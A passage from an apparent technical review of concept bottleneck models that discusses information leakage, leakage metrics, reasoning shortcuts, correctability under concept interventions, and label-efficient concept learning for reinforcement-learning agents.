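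The first two rows are the strongest evidence against standard bottlenecks. The concepts in those datasets carry little information about the answer, and every model predicted them with 100% accuracy. A standard bottleneck still identified the shape correctly every time, while models that blocked the extra information managed about 30%. So roughly 70 points of accuracy came from information that the named concepts don't cover. The standard models also kept information that was irrelevant to the task. In Shapes3D, their units removed about a fifth of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation.

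The remedy worked much less well on photographs. Even the strictest version removed hardly any of the hidden information in CIFAR-10, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult when images vary a lot. The measurement can also miss hidden information. With a low γ, the figure for Shapes3D fell to 2.5% but task accuracy stayed at 100%, so the units must still have been carrying the answer in a form that the measurement barely detected. Outside an experiment, nobody has labels for the facts missing from the list, so a designer would have to choose γ using indirect signs.

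Almudévar and colleagues regard the lost accuracy as an acceptable consequence of using a short concept list. That is reasonable if the purpose is to learn what the named concepts can support, but less attractive to someone who needs the car to brake early in the rain. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign for this reason.

### What makes leakage worse

Parisini and colleagues varied the design of their models to see what increases leakage. Weak concept supervision (a low λ) increased it, but raising λ never eliminated it in models with soft concepts. Above a λ of about 10, task performance dropped or leakage rose again. Representations that can hold more information than the concept needs also leaked more, so unrestricted raw scores leaked more than scores between 0 and 1. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

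The critics' findings also conflict with the advice to keep the decision head readable. A linear head is easy to inspect because it just adds up weighted concepts, but it can't express a rule that depends on combinations of concepts. If the true rule does, training compensates by distorting the concept values. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage in seven of nine comparisons when the head was too simple for the task. The reader of such a model sees a transparent rule applied to distorted inputs. This may partly explain why corrections became less effective when Koh and colleagues gave their x-ray model a linear head, although nobody has shown that it does.

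Concept embedding models are an extreme case. They represent each concept with a vector of numbers instead of a single number, and they often match the accuracy of ordinary networks. Parisini and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which removing up to 90% of the concepts from a bird classifier of this type left its accuracy essentially unchanged. The classifier's accuracy therefore can't have depended much on the named concepts.

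### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy does not help detect leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on artificial scenes that differed only in λ (0.1 and 0.01). Both scored 100% on the concepts and 100% on the task. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with true values, the model with λ = 0.1 matched the best task accuracy any head could reach from those concepts, while the model with λ = 0.01 fell 67 percentage points short of it.

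Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a measure that needs no information theory. They train a predictor on the true concepts, treat its accuracy as a ceiling, and count anything above that ceiling as leakage:

Λ = max(model's accuracy − best accuracy from true concepts, 0)

In one dataset used by Kalampalikis and colleagues, the model must identify items of clothing from eight broad categories such as "tops" and "shoes". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all tops, so the categories alone cannot distinguish them, and a predictor given the true concepts reached 60% accuracy. A standard jointly trained bottleneck reached 91%, so Λ, the surplus, was about 31 points. The researchers then restricted which concepts could influence which answers, so that "T-shirt" depended only on "tops". Accuracy fell to 57% and the surplus disappeared.

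Surplus accuracy is easy to understand and hard to explain away, but it misses a lot of leakage. If the true concepts completely determine the answer, the ceiling is 100% and Λ is zero however much the scores leak. A model that leaks but is otherwise poor can also stay below the ceiling. The measure can overstate leakage too, because the ceiling comes from a linear classifier. If a better predictor from the true concepts exists, some of the apparent surplus is legitimate. The measure also doesn't apply to models with a residual channel, which are supposed to exceed what the concepts allow.

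Parisini and colleagues instead score each concept separately:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

CTL stands for concepts-task leakage, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer, so the score runs from 0 to 1. "Pedestrian ahead" in the driving example would score (1 − 0)/1 = 1. A similar score, ICL, compares the mutual information between two predicted concepts with that between their true values. Both scores were close to zero for models with rounded concepts and independent training, as they should be. CTL's correlation with the damage done by inserting true concepts ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 across datasets. An older score based on training extra networks did worse on most datasets, with a correlation of about zero on images of skin lesions.

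Because CTL measures one concept at a time, it can miss information that the concepts carry jointly. Suppose one action is right when two scores are both slightly high or both slightly low, and another is right when one is high and the other low. Neither score alone helps predict the right action, so both have a CTL of zero, but together they determine it. CTL can also miss leakage when the predictor often gets a concept wrong. These errors remove some of the concept's legitimate information about the right action, and leaked information can replace it without raising the total.

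Makonnen and colleagues avoid both problems by taking all the concepts together and asking what the predicted values add once the true ones are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Makonnen and colleagues estimate leakage by training one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together. They take the second classifier's improvement over the first as the amount of leakage. The weakness of this measure is that it depends on the type of classifier. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, tracked the known amount of leakage most reliably, while random forests often gave negative estimates, even though an amount of information cannot be negative. Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure only on synthetic data, where they could set the amount of leakage.

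Other tests measure behaviour. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares a model's accuracy when it uses its own concept predictions with its accuracy when it is given all the true values. If the head uses what the concepts mean, accuracy should stay the same or rise. It dropped sharply for a "label-free" model, which gets its concepts from pretrained networks without human labels. Such a drop is good evidence of leakage, but its absence is only weak evidence against leakage. Parisini and colleagues found that concept embedding models can leak more and still respond better to true values, because some of them are trained with corrected concepts and learn to store extra information where a correction will select it. Verghese and colleagues study the corrections that do make a decision worse.

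All these measures need true concept labels, and they were designed for classifiers, which also have a correct answer y. Because a policy usually has no such answer, measuring leakage in an agent would require either using a strong reference policy's actions in place of y or comparing the agent's returns when it uses predicted concepts with its returns when it uses true ones, as Grupen did.

### Does better detection mean less leakage?

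Concept accuracy is much easier to measure than leakage, so it would be useful if accurate concepts also leaked less. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) examines whether they do, using a model that sorts news articles into sports, music, food and technology from a photograph and an abstract. A language model proposed 195 concepts, such as "athletic performance", and other networks scored how well each concept matched each article.

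In their jointly trained models, concepts detected with moderate or high accuracy had significantly less task leakage than poorly detected ones. Concepts with more task leakage also had more leakage between concepts. The researchers concluded that reducing one of these faults might reduce the others, and built a model called f-CBM to test this.

f-CBM adds two things to a standard bottleneck. The first is a training penalty on the squared difference between the information that the predicted and true concepts hold about the answer. The second is a more flexible head, a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a curve for the effect of each concept on each class and adds the curves up. A person can still plot and read each curve. The new head halved the concept error and cut task leakage by 30%, which fits the finding by Parisini and colleagues that heads that are too simple cause leakage.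 The penalty cut task leakage by 73%, and accuracy fell by only about 0.2 percentage points. Leakage between concepts also fell, although the penalty didn't target it.

The effect is visible in single concepts such as "athletic performance". Early in training, its scores differed between articles on food, music and technology, though those subjects don't differ in how much they involve athletics. By the end, the scores for all three were almost the same, and only sports articles stood out.

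These results support a link between detection and leakage, but they don't justify substituting one measure for the other. On the news articles, an independently trained bottleneck detected concepts more accurately than f-CBM (an error of 0.045 against 0.079) but had about five times the task leakage (0.027 against 0.005). Parisini's pair of models had identical concept accuracy and very different leakage. Poor detection and leakage may share causes, such as weak supervision, so that they rise and fall together within one kind of model but not across different kinds.

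f-CBM's low leakage scores are also unsurprising, since it is trained to minimise nearly the same quantity that the researchers report. Their correction test provides more independent evidence, as f-CBM was the only one of four models whose accuracy rose consistently when they inserted true concepts. But these "true" concepts were automatic similarity scores, not human judgements of the articles. The loss of accuracy was also not always small. On photographs and descriptions of 15 bird species, the smaller version of f-CBM reached 79.3%, against 91.3% for a network without a bottleneck.

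### Right answers from misnamed concepts

Removing leakage does not guarantee that a concept means what its name suggests. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that a concept can be unfaithful without any leakage, and that a head can use leaked information even when the concept is faithful.

In the simplest case, a predictor infers a concept from the wrong evidence. If every bird with visible wings in the training photographs appears against a blue sky, the predictor can learn to detect "wings" from the blue background. Concept labels don't prevent this, because the background matches them perfectly until the data include a bird with visible wings in another setting, such as a tree. Margeloiu and colleagues questioned in 2021 whether concept predictions depend on the right parts of an image.

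A predictor can also attach a concept's name to the wrong thing altogether. Researchers have studied this mainly in neuro-symbolic systems, in which a network predicts the concepts and a fixed, human-written logical rule turns them into an answer. These systems usually train on final answers, without concept labels. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) analysed how these systems reach high accuracy through concepts with unintended meanings, a failure called a reasoning shortcut.

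Adding handwritten digits shows how this can happen. Suppose the system knows the rules of addition and trains on two examples, an image of 4 and 5 with the answer 9 and an image of 3 and 2 with the answer 5. It could learn to recognise the four digits, but it could equally learn to read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. It would still get both answers right, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. If it later met 4 and 3 together, it would read them as 3 and 1 and answer 4 instead of 7.

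More examples would rule out this mistake, because each new pair of digits adds an equation that the readings must satisfy. But a single answer often fits many readings. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) notes that nine pairs of digits from 1 to 9 add up to 10, and that training on an answer of 10 doesn't favor any of them. A reasoning shortcut fits the training answers as well as the correct reading does, so ordinary training doesn't penalize it.

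Some shortcuts persist however much data is used, because the rule itself is symmetrical. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A predictor that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops at all the right times, but the display reads "red light" when the car has stopped for a pedestrian.

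The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts under a different rule. Marconato and colleagues imagine an emergency vehicle that may pass a red light if no pedestrian is in the road. If the predictor misses a pedestrian and reports only a red light, the new rule, applied correctly, sends the vehicle forward. The same fault undermines formal verification. Engineers could validly prove that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true, but the proof would not show that it stops for actual pedestrians.

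*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such failures in general to symmetries in the rules. For example, an agent's rule might depend only on the angle between the direction it faces and the direction to its goal. A predictor that rotates every direction by 90 degrees would then get all the directions wrong while still giving the correct angle.

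The leakage measures can miss these errors. Suppose pedestrians and red lights are equally common and independent, and the predictor swaps their names. Each predicted concept then holds as much information about stopping as the true one, so CTL is zero, and surplus accuracy is zero too. Checking the concepts against labels would expose the swap, although the same check can miss leakage.

Labels are also the main remedy. *Soft Symbol Grounding* finds that one labelled image per digit can resolve the ambiguity left by the sums. The argument therefore applies less to ordinary concept bottlenecks, which are trained with concept labels from the start. Their concept names are unlikely to be completely swapped unless the labels have very little weight in training. The argument is stronger against designs that use few labels, and against the hope that good behaviour alone can confirm what a concept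 means. In reinforcement learning, reward takes the place of the final answer and usually provides even less information about the concepts.

### Swapping predictors between models

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, devised a test for whether a concept's meaning is specific to one model. They trained several models separately on the same concept list, then connected one model's concept predictor to another's decision head. The swap should make little difference if "red" means red in both models, but if each model encodes concepts in its own way, the decision head will decode the predictor's output incorrectly.

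The test used simple drawings of coloured shapes, with ten yes/no concepts and five possible answers, so guessing would be right about 20% of the time. All the models were trained jointly. The table gives the results for standard models at three levels of concept supervision.

| Weight on concept loss (λ) | Own head | Swapped head | Concepts matching their labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% |
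| 0.1 | 100.0% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

At the lowest weight, the models solved the task almost perfectly, although their concepts matched the labels only about as often as a coin toss would. Judging the models by their answers alone would not have revealed this mismatch. Swapped accuracy also varied widely between pairs. The researchers attribute this to each model learning its own arrangement of the concepts, with two arrangements sometimes agreeing by chance.

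The proposed remedy is to train each predictor with five heads at once and hide a random fifth of the concepts from each head at every step. A private code is then less useful, because it has to work for all five heads. At λ = 0.1, this raised swapped accuracy from 26% to 49%, and a further penalty on relying on unreliable concepts raised it to about 51%. Agreement with the labels rose only to 62%, so most of the problem remained. Increasing λ to 1 removed the problem without reducing accuracy in this simple task.

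The results on bird photographs were much more favourable to concept bottlenecks. With λ = 1, swapping lowered accuracy only from 70.7% to 70.2%, and none of the 112 concepts failed the researchers' reliability test. When the researchers fed each head true concepts in a scrambled order, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 0.5%, which is chance level for 200 species. The heads were therefore responding to which concepts were present, not just how many.

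This supports the advocates, but it covers only faults that differ between models. If every predictor learns "wings" from a blue sky, they will all agree, and swapping them will change nothing. The bird data make a shared shortcut quite possible because all birds of a species usually have the same labels, so a predictor could recognise the species first and then output its labels. The new test also didn't cover the λ of 0.01 that Koh and colleagues used for their bird models, although the weights in the two studies may not be directly comparable.

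Good averages can also hide individual failures. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, five predictors gave "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, though their predictions that its plumage was black matched almost perfectly. The model misidentified the bird as a shiny cowbird, another dark species, and the disputed leg colour accounted for a large share of the uncertainty in that answer. Two predictors gave grey legs a very high probability and two gave it a very low one, so a supervisor with only one of those four would have seen a confident prediction and no sign of the disagreement.

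## The case for judging a model by how it responds to correction

Almudévar and colleagues would remove leaked information and accept lower accuracy, but Espinosa Zarlenga would keep it because real concept lists almost never contain everything a task needs. Labelling concepts is expensive, and nobody can foresee every concept that a later task will require. Asking a language model to propose the concepts doesn't solve the problem, since classifiers built that way still perform worse than ordinary networks. Espinosa Zarlenga also cites user studies in which people prioritized accuracy over interpretability.

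The proposal is to let the missing information through and judge the model by how it responds when someone corrects its concepts. A model that uses concepts the way an expert does should become more accurate as it receives more true values, whereas one that only displays them will not. Corrections can also supply information that the model could not have inferred. For example, a radiologist who already knows that a patient has bone spurs can enter that finding before the model processes the x-ray.

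### Two conditions for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it compensates for gaps in the concept list without interfering with corrections. The definition splits the representation of each concept i into C̄ᵢ, which a correction overwrites, and a residual Rᵢ, which the correction leaves unchanged. R stands for all the residuals together. In a model with a residual channel, C̄ᵢ is the named unit and R is the set of unnamed units.

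The first condition is sufficiency:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

The right-hand side is the information that the concept list leaves out, and sufficiency requires the residual to contain nearly all of it.

The second condition is localisation:

I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Here the subscript −i means "all the concepts except i". The right-hand side is the information that the true value of concept i adds to the true values of the other concepts. The left-hand side is the information that the overwritable part adds to the rest of the model's representation. If the two match, the model keeps its information about the concept in the part that a correction overwrites.

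Suppose the driving policy that should brake earlier for pedestrians on wet roads has only one concept, "pedestrian ahead", which is now true half the time. Half the roads are wet, whether or not there is a pedestrian, and the car should drive on if the way is clear. Once the concept is known, the image still provides half a bit of information about the right action, because the road surface matters only when there is a pedestrian. A residual that records "wet" or "dry" supplies that half bit, so sufficiency holds. The concept provides one bit about the right action, and the named unit also adds one bit to what the residual provides, so localisation holds too.

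If the residual records the pedestrian as well as the road, sufficiency still holds, but localisation fails because the named unit adds nothing to what the residual already contains. The head can then work without using the named unit, so correcting that unit can have no effect, as in the Door Key agent with a residual channel.

Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that these conditions describe only the information available to the head, not how the head uses it. A hybrid model, which has a bottleneck plus a residual channel, can separate the two kinds of information cleanly and still ignore corrections. The conditions are therefore meant as necessary for a model to be both accurate and correctable. Verghese and colleagues have since proved that meeting them does not prevent harmful corrections.

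### The intervention loss

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the usual task and concept losses:

L_int = average of L_task( f(g(x | C := c)), y )

C := c means that every concept is set to its true value. At each training step, the model processes an image, the training program overwrites all the named concepts with their labels, and the head predicts the answer from those labels and the unchanged residual. L_int is the error of that prediction, and the weight λ_int sets how much it counts. Independent training is the extreme case, in which the head trains only on true concepts.

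The link to sufficiency has a short proof. If the head makes the best possible use of what it receives, its expected loss equals the uncertainty that remains about the answer:

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

Training cannot change H(Y | C), which depends only on the task and the concept list. The loss can therefore fall only if I(Y; R | C) rises, meaning that the residual carries more of the information the concepts leave out. In the driving example, the loss is half a bit if the residual is empty and zero if it records the road surface.

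The proof assumes that the loss is cross-entropy (the standard one for classifiers), that the head is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, and that a corrected representation consists of exactly the true concepts and a residual. The last assumption holds by design in a hybrid model. It less obviously holds for concept embeddings, where one vector carries both the concept and the extra information. The result also describes the best possible solution, which training on a finite dataset may not reach.

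Nothing comparable exists for localisation. L_int is just as low when the residual duplicates the pedestrian as when it records only the road, so the loss alone doesn't favour the second arrangement, which is the one a supervisor needs. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that training will favour it anyway, because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions before complicated ones. If a concept's true value always arrives in the same place, the simplest solution is for the head to read it there and for the rest of the network to supply only what is missing, since encoding the concept again would be extra work.

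This is plausible, but the ordinary task loss still applies to uncorrected predictions, and a second copy of a concept in the residual can improve those predictions when the named unit is wrong. Experiments are needed to show whether training favors the simpler solution.

All the experiments so far use classifiers. For a policy, L_int would have to use a reinforcement learning loss, computed while the agent acts on true concept values. An agent that acts on true values will also reach different situations from one that acts on its own predictions.

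### Twenty-two concepts and 500 unnamed units

The main test uses the same 200 bird species as Koh and colleagues but a deliberately short list of concepts. The usual 112 attributes fall into 28 groups, such as wing colour and size. Espinosa Zarlenga kept seven randomly chosen groups, which left 22 attributes.

On this short list, several leaky models barely responded to corrections or got worse. They included a hybrid with 500 unnamed units and a concept embedding model trained without its usual method of inserting true concepts at random. When trained with the full 112 attributes, all of them responded, some only slightly. Leakage therefore interfered with corrections most when the concept list was incomplete, which is also when a model most needs the extra information.

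Adding L_int made the large hybrid respond well to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga compared it with an independently trained strict bottleneck. Before any corrections, the hybrid identified 73.31% of the birds and the strict model identified 47.61%. After several corrections, the hybrid was more accurate than the strict model was with all 22 concepts corrected.

The hybrid's concepts were almost as accurate as the strict model's. Espinosa Zarlenga measured an average ROC-AUC of 93.65% for the hybrid and 93.90% for the strict model. ROC-AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen photograph with the attribute higher than one without it, so guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%.

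Both heads were linear, so each input had one weight per species. To compare how the two heads used the concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga also counted, for each species, how many of the five inputs with the largest weights were the same in both models.

| Models compared | Shared inputs among the top five |
|---|---|
| Two strict models with different random starts | 4.45 |
| Hybrid with L_int and strict model | 4.31 |
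| Hybrid without L_int and strict model | 2.01 |

With L_int, the hybrid put most of its largest weights on the same concepts as the strict model did, even though the hybrid's 522 inputs also included unnamed units.

These results refute the claim that leakage necessarily makes a model uncorrectable. They are weaker evidence that the two models decide in the same way, because the overlap count ignores small weights, and 500 small weights can add up. If five concepts each add 2 points to a species' score and 500 unnamed units each add 0.1, the concepts fill the top five places but contribute 10 points, while the unnamed units contribute 50. The accuracy gap of almost 26 percentage points shows that the unnamed units strongly influenced the hybrid's answers.

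The gap also overstates how much strictness generally reduces accuracy, because it reflects only seven attribute groups. When Almudévar and colleagues used twelve groups of bird attributes, their strictest model lost only about four points. Independent training, which tends to reduce accuracy, may also account for part of the gap.

Espinosa Zarlenga found the same trends on four more tasks, though two of them needed qualifications. The first was a set of scene photographs with 717 categories and only about 20 examples of each. The unnamed units could easily memorise so little training data, so training switched off a random 75% of those units at a time. The second was an animal dataset with only nine of its 85 attributes. There, L_int made some models without a residual channel more accurate than the strict baseline at first, but they lost accuracy as corrections came in. These models held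 their extra information in the concept scores themselves, so every correction erased some of it, and avoiding this requires storing the information somewhere that corrections don't overwrite.

### A correctable network without a concept loss

Espinosa Zarlenga also applied L_int to an opaque network with no concept loss. The method selected 22 units near the end of the network, assigned each an attribute, and overwrote them with the true attribute values during training. Nothing penalised the network for the values those units took when they weren't overwritten, and many other units also fed the head.

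The network became correctable, and its accuracy rose as the experimenter inserted true attributes. The assigned units had also come to track their attributes, with an average ROC-AUC of 80.79%. Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as evidence for the simplicity hypothesis. The head learned what a 1 in the "black wing" position meant, and the rest of the network then learned to put similar values there because they were useful.

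The network trained without a concept loss, but it still received concept information because L_int inserts the true labels. Its units were also much less accurate than those of the models trained to predict concepts (94%). A supervisor who relied on them would often be misled, even though the network responded properly to corrections.

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, separated correction from detection more sharply. They started with ordinary trained networks and fitted a probe to predict concepts from a middle layer. To make a correction, they searched for a small change to that layer's activations that would make the probe predict the desired values, then ran the rest of the network on the changed activations. They also retrained only the later layers so that the network would answer correctly after such changes.

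On synthetic data, this made corrections about as effective as in a concept bottleneck. The probe's score for detecting concepts stayed at 0.716 because the middle layer had not changed, while the bottleneck scored 0.837. On chest x-rays, corrections did not help the original network, but after retraining it responded to them better than a bottleneck did. The x-ray task was favourable because the concepts were the individual findings and the network had to predict whether there was any finding at all, which left the head little to compute once it received the true findings.

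Engineers can make a network respond to concepts without making it any better at recognising them. A good response to correction shows that the head can use a concept when someone supplies it, but not that the network had detected the concept or that the concept determined the answer before correction.

Wang and Veitch (2025) conclude in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that in language models, too, a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited place encodes the behaviour. They studied a method that makes a model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, the components that pass information between words. The method picks the heads whose activity best distinguishes true answers from false ones. The best edits they found at those heads worked about as well as retraining across the whole model. But the best edits at 16 random heads often worked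 just as well, and so did edits at five of 24 single heads chosen at random.

The comparison with concept models is imperfect because Wang and Veitch optimised the edit to suit the network, whereas a concept correction is fixed in advance, usually at 0 or 1. A response to correction is therefore more informative in an ordinary concept bottleneck. But training with L_int optimises the network to suit the edit, so success on the same kind of correction partly reflects that training. Espinosa Zarlenga also chose λ_int by how well each model responded to corrections on validation data. The concept accuracy and the overlap in weights are more independent evidence because neither was used to choose λ_int.

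### Whether the objection can be tested

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that many complaints about leakage are unfalsifiable, because critics say leakage makes models less interpretable but researchers have no agreed way to measure interpretability. The hybrid does about as well as the strict model or better on the usual substitutes, which are concept accuracy, response to correction and the weights of the head.

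This is a fair criticism of papers that never define "interpretable", but it goes too far as a criticism of the whole position. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) had already formally defined interpretability by whether a model's concepts align with those of a human observer, and had linked this definition to leakage. The leakage scores of Parisini and colleagues are measurements too, although a high score does not by itself show that anyone misunderstands the model.

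Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, turned the objection into a direct test. They disable the residual channel by replacing its values with ones that do not depend on the current image, such as an average over the training data. Then they count how often the answer stays the same:

SIS = P(answer with the channel = answer without it)

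SIS stands for Sidechannel Independence Score. A score of 1 means disabling the channel never changes the answer. When Debot and Marra trained models only for accuracy, the models scored low, even on adding handwritten digits, where the concepts contain all the information required. Debot and Marra also point out that a model can respond very well to corrections while still relying heavily on unnamed information.

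Espinosa Zarlenga did not report this score for the bird hybrid, but the accuracy figures suggest a lower bound. If the hybrid with its channel disabled did no better than the strict model's 47.61%, disabling the channel must change at least a quarter of its answers. The hybrid is therefore less interpretable than the strict model on this measure, though the experiment could have shown otherwise.

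Debot and Marra also penalised models during training for changing their answers when the channel was off. In one model that judged from photographs whether celebrities were young, this moved most of the weight from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair. Accuracy was 84.75%, against 84.94% without the penalty. The penalty can reduce accuracy much more when the concepts are incomplete or the head is too simple. For example, a linear head cannot compute whether exactly one of two concepts is true, so it needs the channel even when both concepts are on the list.

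Espinosa Zarlenga also co-wrote *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero et al., 2026), which agrees that existing definitions are inadequate and proposes four testable conditions to replace them. One is that a user can correctly predict the model's outputs. Someone who knows the concept values and the head's weights could calculate a strict model's answer, but for the hybrid they would also need the values of its 500 unnamed units. This condition therefore favours the strict model, whatever its accuracy.

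### What a partial explanation leaves out

Critics worry that a partial explanation can omit the factor that decided the case. If two bird species share all 22 attributes, the hybrid can show the same concept values for both and still name them correctly, because its unnamed units distinguish them. The concept values are accurate, but they don't explain why the model chose one species over the other.

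Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model with an incomplete list also gives only a partial explanation, and its answers are less accurate. The paper therefore finds no good argument for the strict model in that case.

The reply confuses explaining the correct answer with explaining the model's answer. The 22 attributes in a strict model can't fully explain why a bird belongs to its species. But if nothing leaks, they fully determine the model's answer, even when it is wrong. The hybrid is right more often, but its attributes don't fully determine its answer.

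Which matters more depends on the use. A birdwatcher who wants the right name should choose the hybrid. A bank that must show that its lending model ignores ethnicity has a reason to prefer the strict model, because the hybrid's unnamed units could encode ethnicity from other data without the concept display revealing it. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but sets them aside because they affect neural networks in general. That is true, but one of the main reasons to build a strict bottleneck is to keep unwanted information away from the head.

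The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, adding a separate unit for the missing task information so that the named units can represent only their concepts. That would be a hybrid model with stricter named units. The two sides still disagree about how much the unnamed part should be allowed to decide.

How well a model responds to correction may also depend on where it is used. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) found that concept embedding models responded well to corrections on ordinary bird photographs but much less well on photographs with added noise, where they were significantly less accurate even with every concept corrected. The noise had distorted the leaked information, and correcting the concepts did not remove it. An ordinary concept bottleneck reached the same accuracy on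 both kinds of image once all its concepts were correct, because nothing from the image remained in its representation.

Their remedy is to reduce the extra information about a concept when the model is unsure of that concept, by multiplying it by 1 − H(p), where p is the predicted probability of the concept and H(p) is its uncertainty in bits. At p = 0.99 the extra information keeps about 92% of its strength, and at p = 0.5 it keeps none. This works only if the model becomes less certain in unfamiliar conditions, as it did with the noisy bird images. A model that stayed confident would keep using the distorted information.

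## How concept errors change actions and returns

A concept error lowers an agent's return only if the wrong value changes the action and the new action is worse. Many errors do neither, as when a Door Key agent that has already gone through the door misreads the door's column and still walks to the green square. An agent that takes one wrong turn can often turn back. But a mistake can lead an agent into situations where its concept predictor is less accurate, which can't happen to a classifier.

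### Errors in the labels

Some errors come from the people or programs that label the training data. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped each yes/no bird attribute in the training data with a fixed probability, then trained a concept bottleneck with a linear head on the altered data.

| Labels flipped | Concepts predicted correctly | Birds identified |
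|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% |

With 40% of labels flipped, average concept accuracy was 85.4%, but the errors were concentrated in the roughly 23% of concepts that lost more accuracy than the average. These vulnerable concepts were right only 39.6% of the time, while the rest were right 98.6% of the time. The vulnerable concepts also mattered most, since for 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights in the head all belonged to this group.

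Label errors probably affect rare attributes most. If 5% of birds have orange legs and 40% of the labels are flipped, about 41% of birds will be labeled "orange legs", but only 7% of those will actually have them.

The wrong labels damaged the decision head too. When Park and colleagues gave the model every true concept value, it identified 99.8% of birds after clean training but only 53.1% after training with 40% of labels flipped. That is a harsh test, since yes/no labels carry no information once half of them are randomly flipped. Real annotators also don't make mistakes at random. They presumably make more mistakes on ambiguous attributes, which could harm the model more or less than random flips, depending on how much the head relies on those attributes.

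An agent's concept predictor also makes errors in situations that its training images didn't include, such as those that only a better policy reaches. So the designer of a concept-based policy has to decide when to collect labels as well as how many. A predictor that has learned a shortcut can also fail in a familiar place if the scenery changes.

### Learning concepts from a few hundred images

LICORICE, Ye and colleagues' method, divides a fixed labelling budget across two rounds for the grid worlds, four for CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and five for the Atari games. Each round has four steps.

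1. The current policy plays, and the program keeps each image with a probability of 10% (2% in CartPole). Consecutive frames are almost identical, so skipping most of them gives a more varied collection. The program stops when it has four to ten times as many images as it can afford to label in that round.
2. Five concept networks, each trained separately on the labels so far, predict the concepts in every image. The program requests labels for the images on which they disagree most, in small batches, and retrains the five networks after each batch.
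3. The policy's own concept predictor trains on all the labels collected so far. The program then freezes it.
4. The decision head trains by ordinary reinforcement learning on the frozen predictor's outputs, and the improved policy collects the images for the next round.

For a concept with categories, disagreement is one minus the share of networks that predict the most common category. If three of the five networks predict "door open" and two predict "door closed", the disagreement is 0.4. For a continuous concept, disagreement is the variance of the five predictions. In Boxing and Pong, the last round also trains a new head from scratch. Training penalizes the new head for behaving too differently from the old one, because the labels come from situations the old policy visited.

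The table compares the results with the number of labels used by the joint training method of Zabounidis and colleagues. Each label covers all the concepts in an image. Reward is a percentage of what a policy earned when trained on true concept values. The last two columns show the results when the AI model GPT-4o supplied the labels.

| Environment | Labels | Labels for joint training | Concept error | Reward | Concept error, GPT-4o labels | Reward, GPT-4o labels |
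|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 4 million | 0.02* | 100% | 0.25* | 6% |
| Door Key | 300 | 4 million | 5% | 99% | 31% | 83% |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 300 | 1 million | 0% | 99% | 13% | 88% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 15 million | 5% | 100% | 98% | 22% |
| Pong | 5,000 | 10 million | 24% | 100% | 71% | 13% |

*Mean squared error, because CartPole's concepts are continuous.

With accurate labels, LICORICE lost almost no reward while using roughly 2,000 to 13,000 times fewer labels. Those labels came from the games' code or memory, so the experiment shows how few labels a perfect annotator would have to provide, and a tired human would do worse.

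The reward depended heavily on which images were labelled. When Ye and colleagues used all their Door Key labels on the first 300 images the agent saw, the predictor got 46% of concepts wrong and the agent earned 46% of the best reward. Labelling images at random moments during training raised the reward to 89% of the best. In CartPole, labelling in one round instead of four cut the reward to 53%.

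Removing the disagreement step had a stranger effect in Dynamic Obstacles, where the agent must reach a goal without hitting two moving balls. The average reward fell to 58%, with a standard deviation of 53 points over five runs, but the concept error still rounded to zero and so did not reveal the problem. Those reward figures would result if three runs succeeded and two earned nothing. The failures may have come from chance variation in reinforcement learning, or from a few concept prediction errors where accuracy mattered most.

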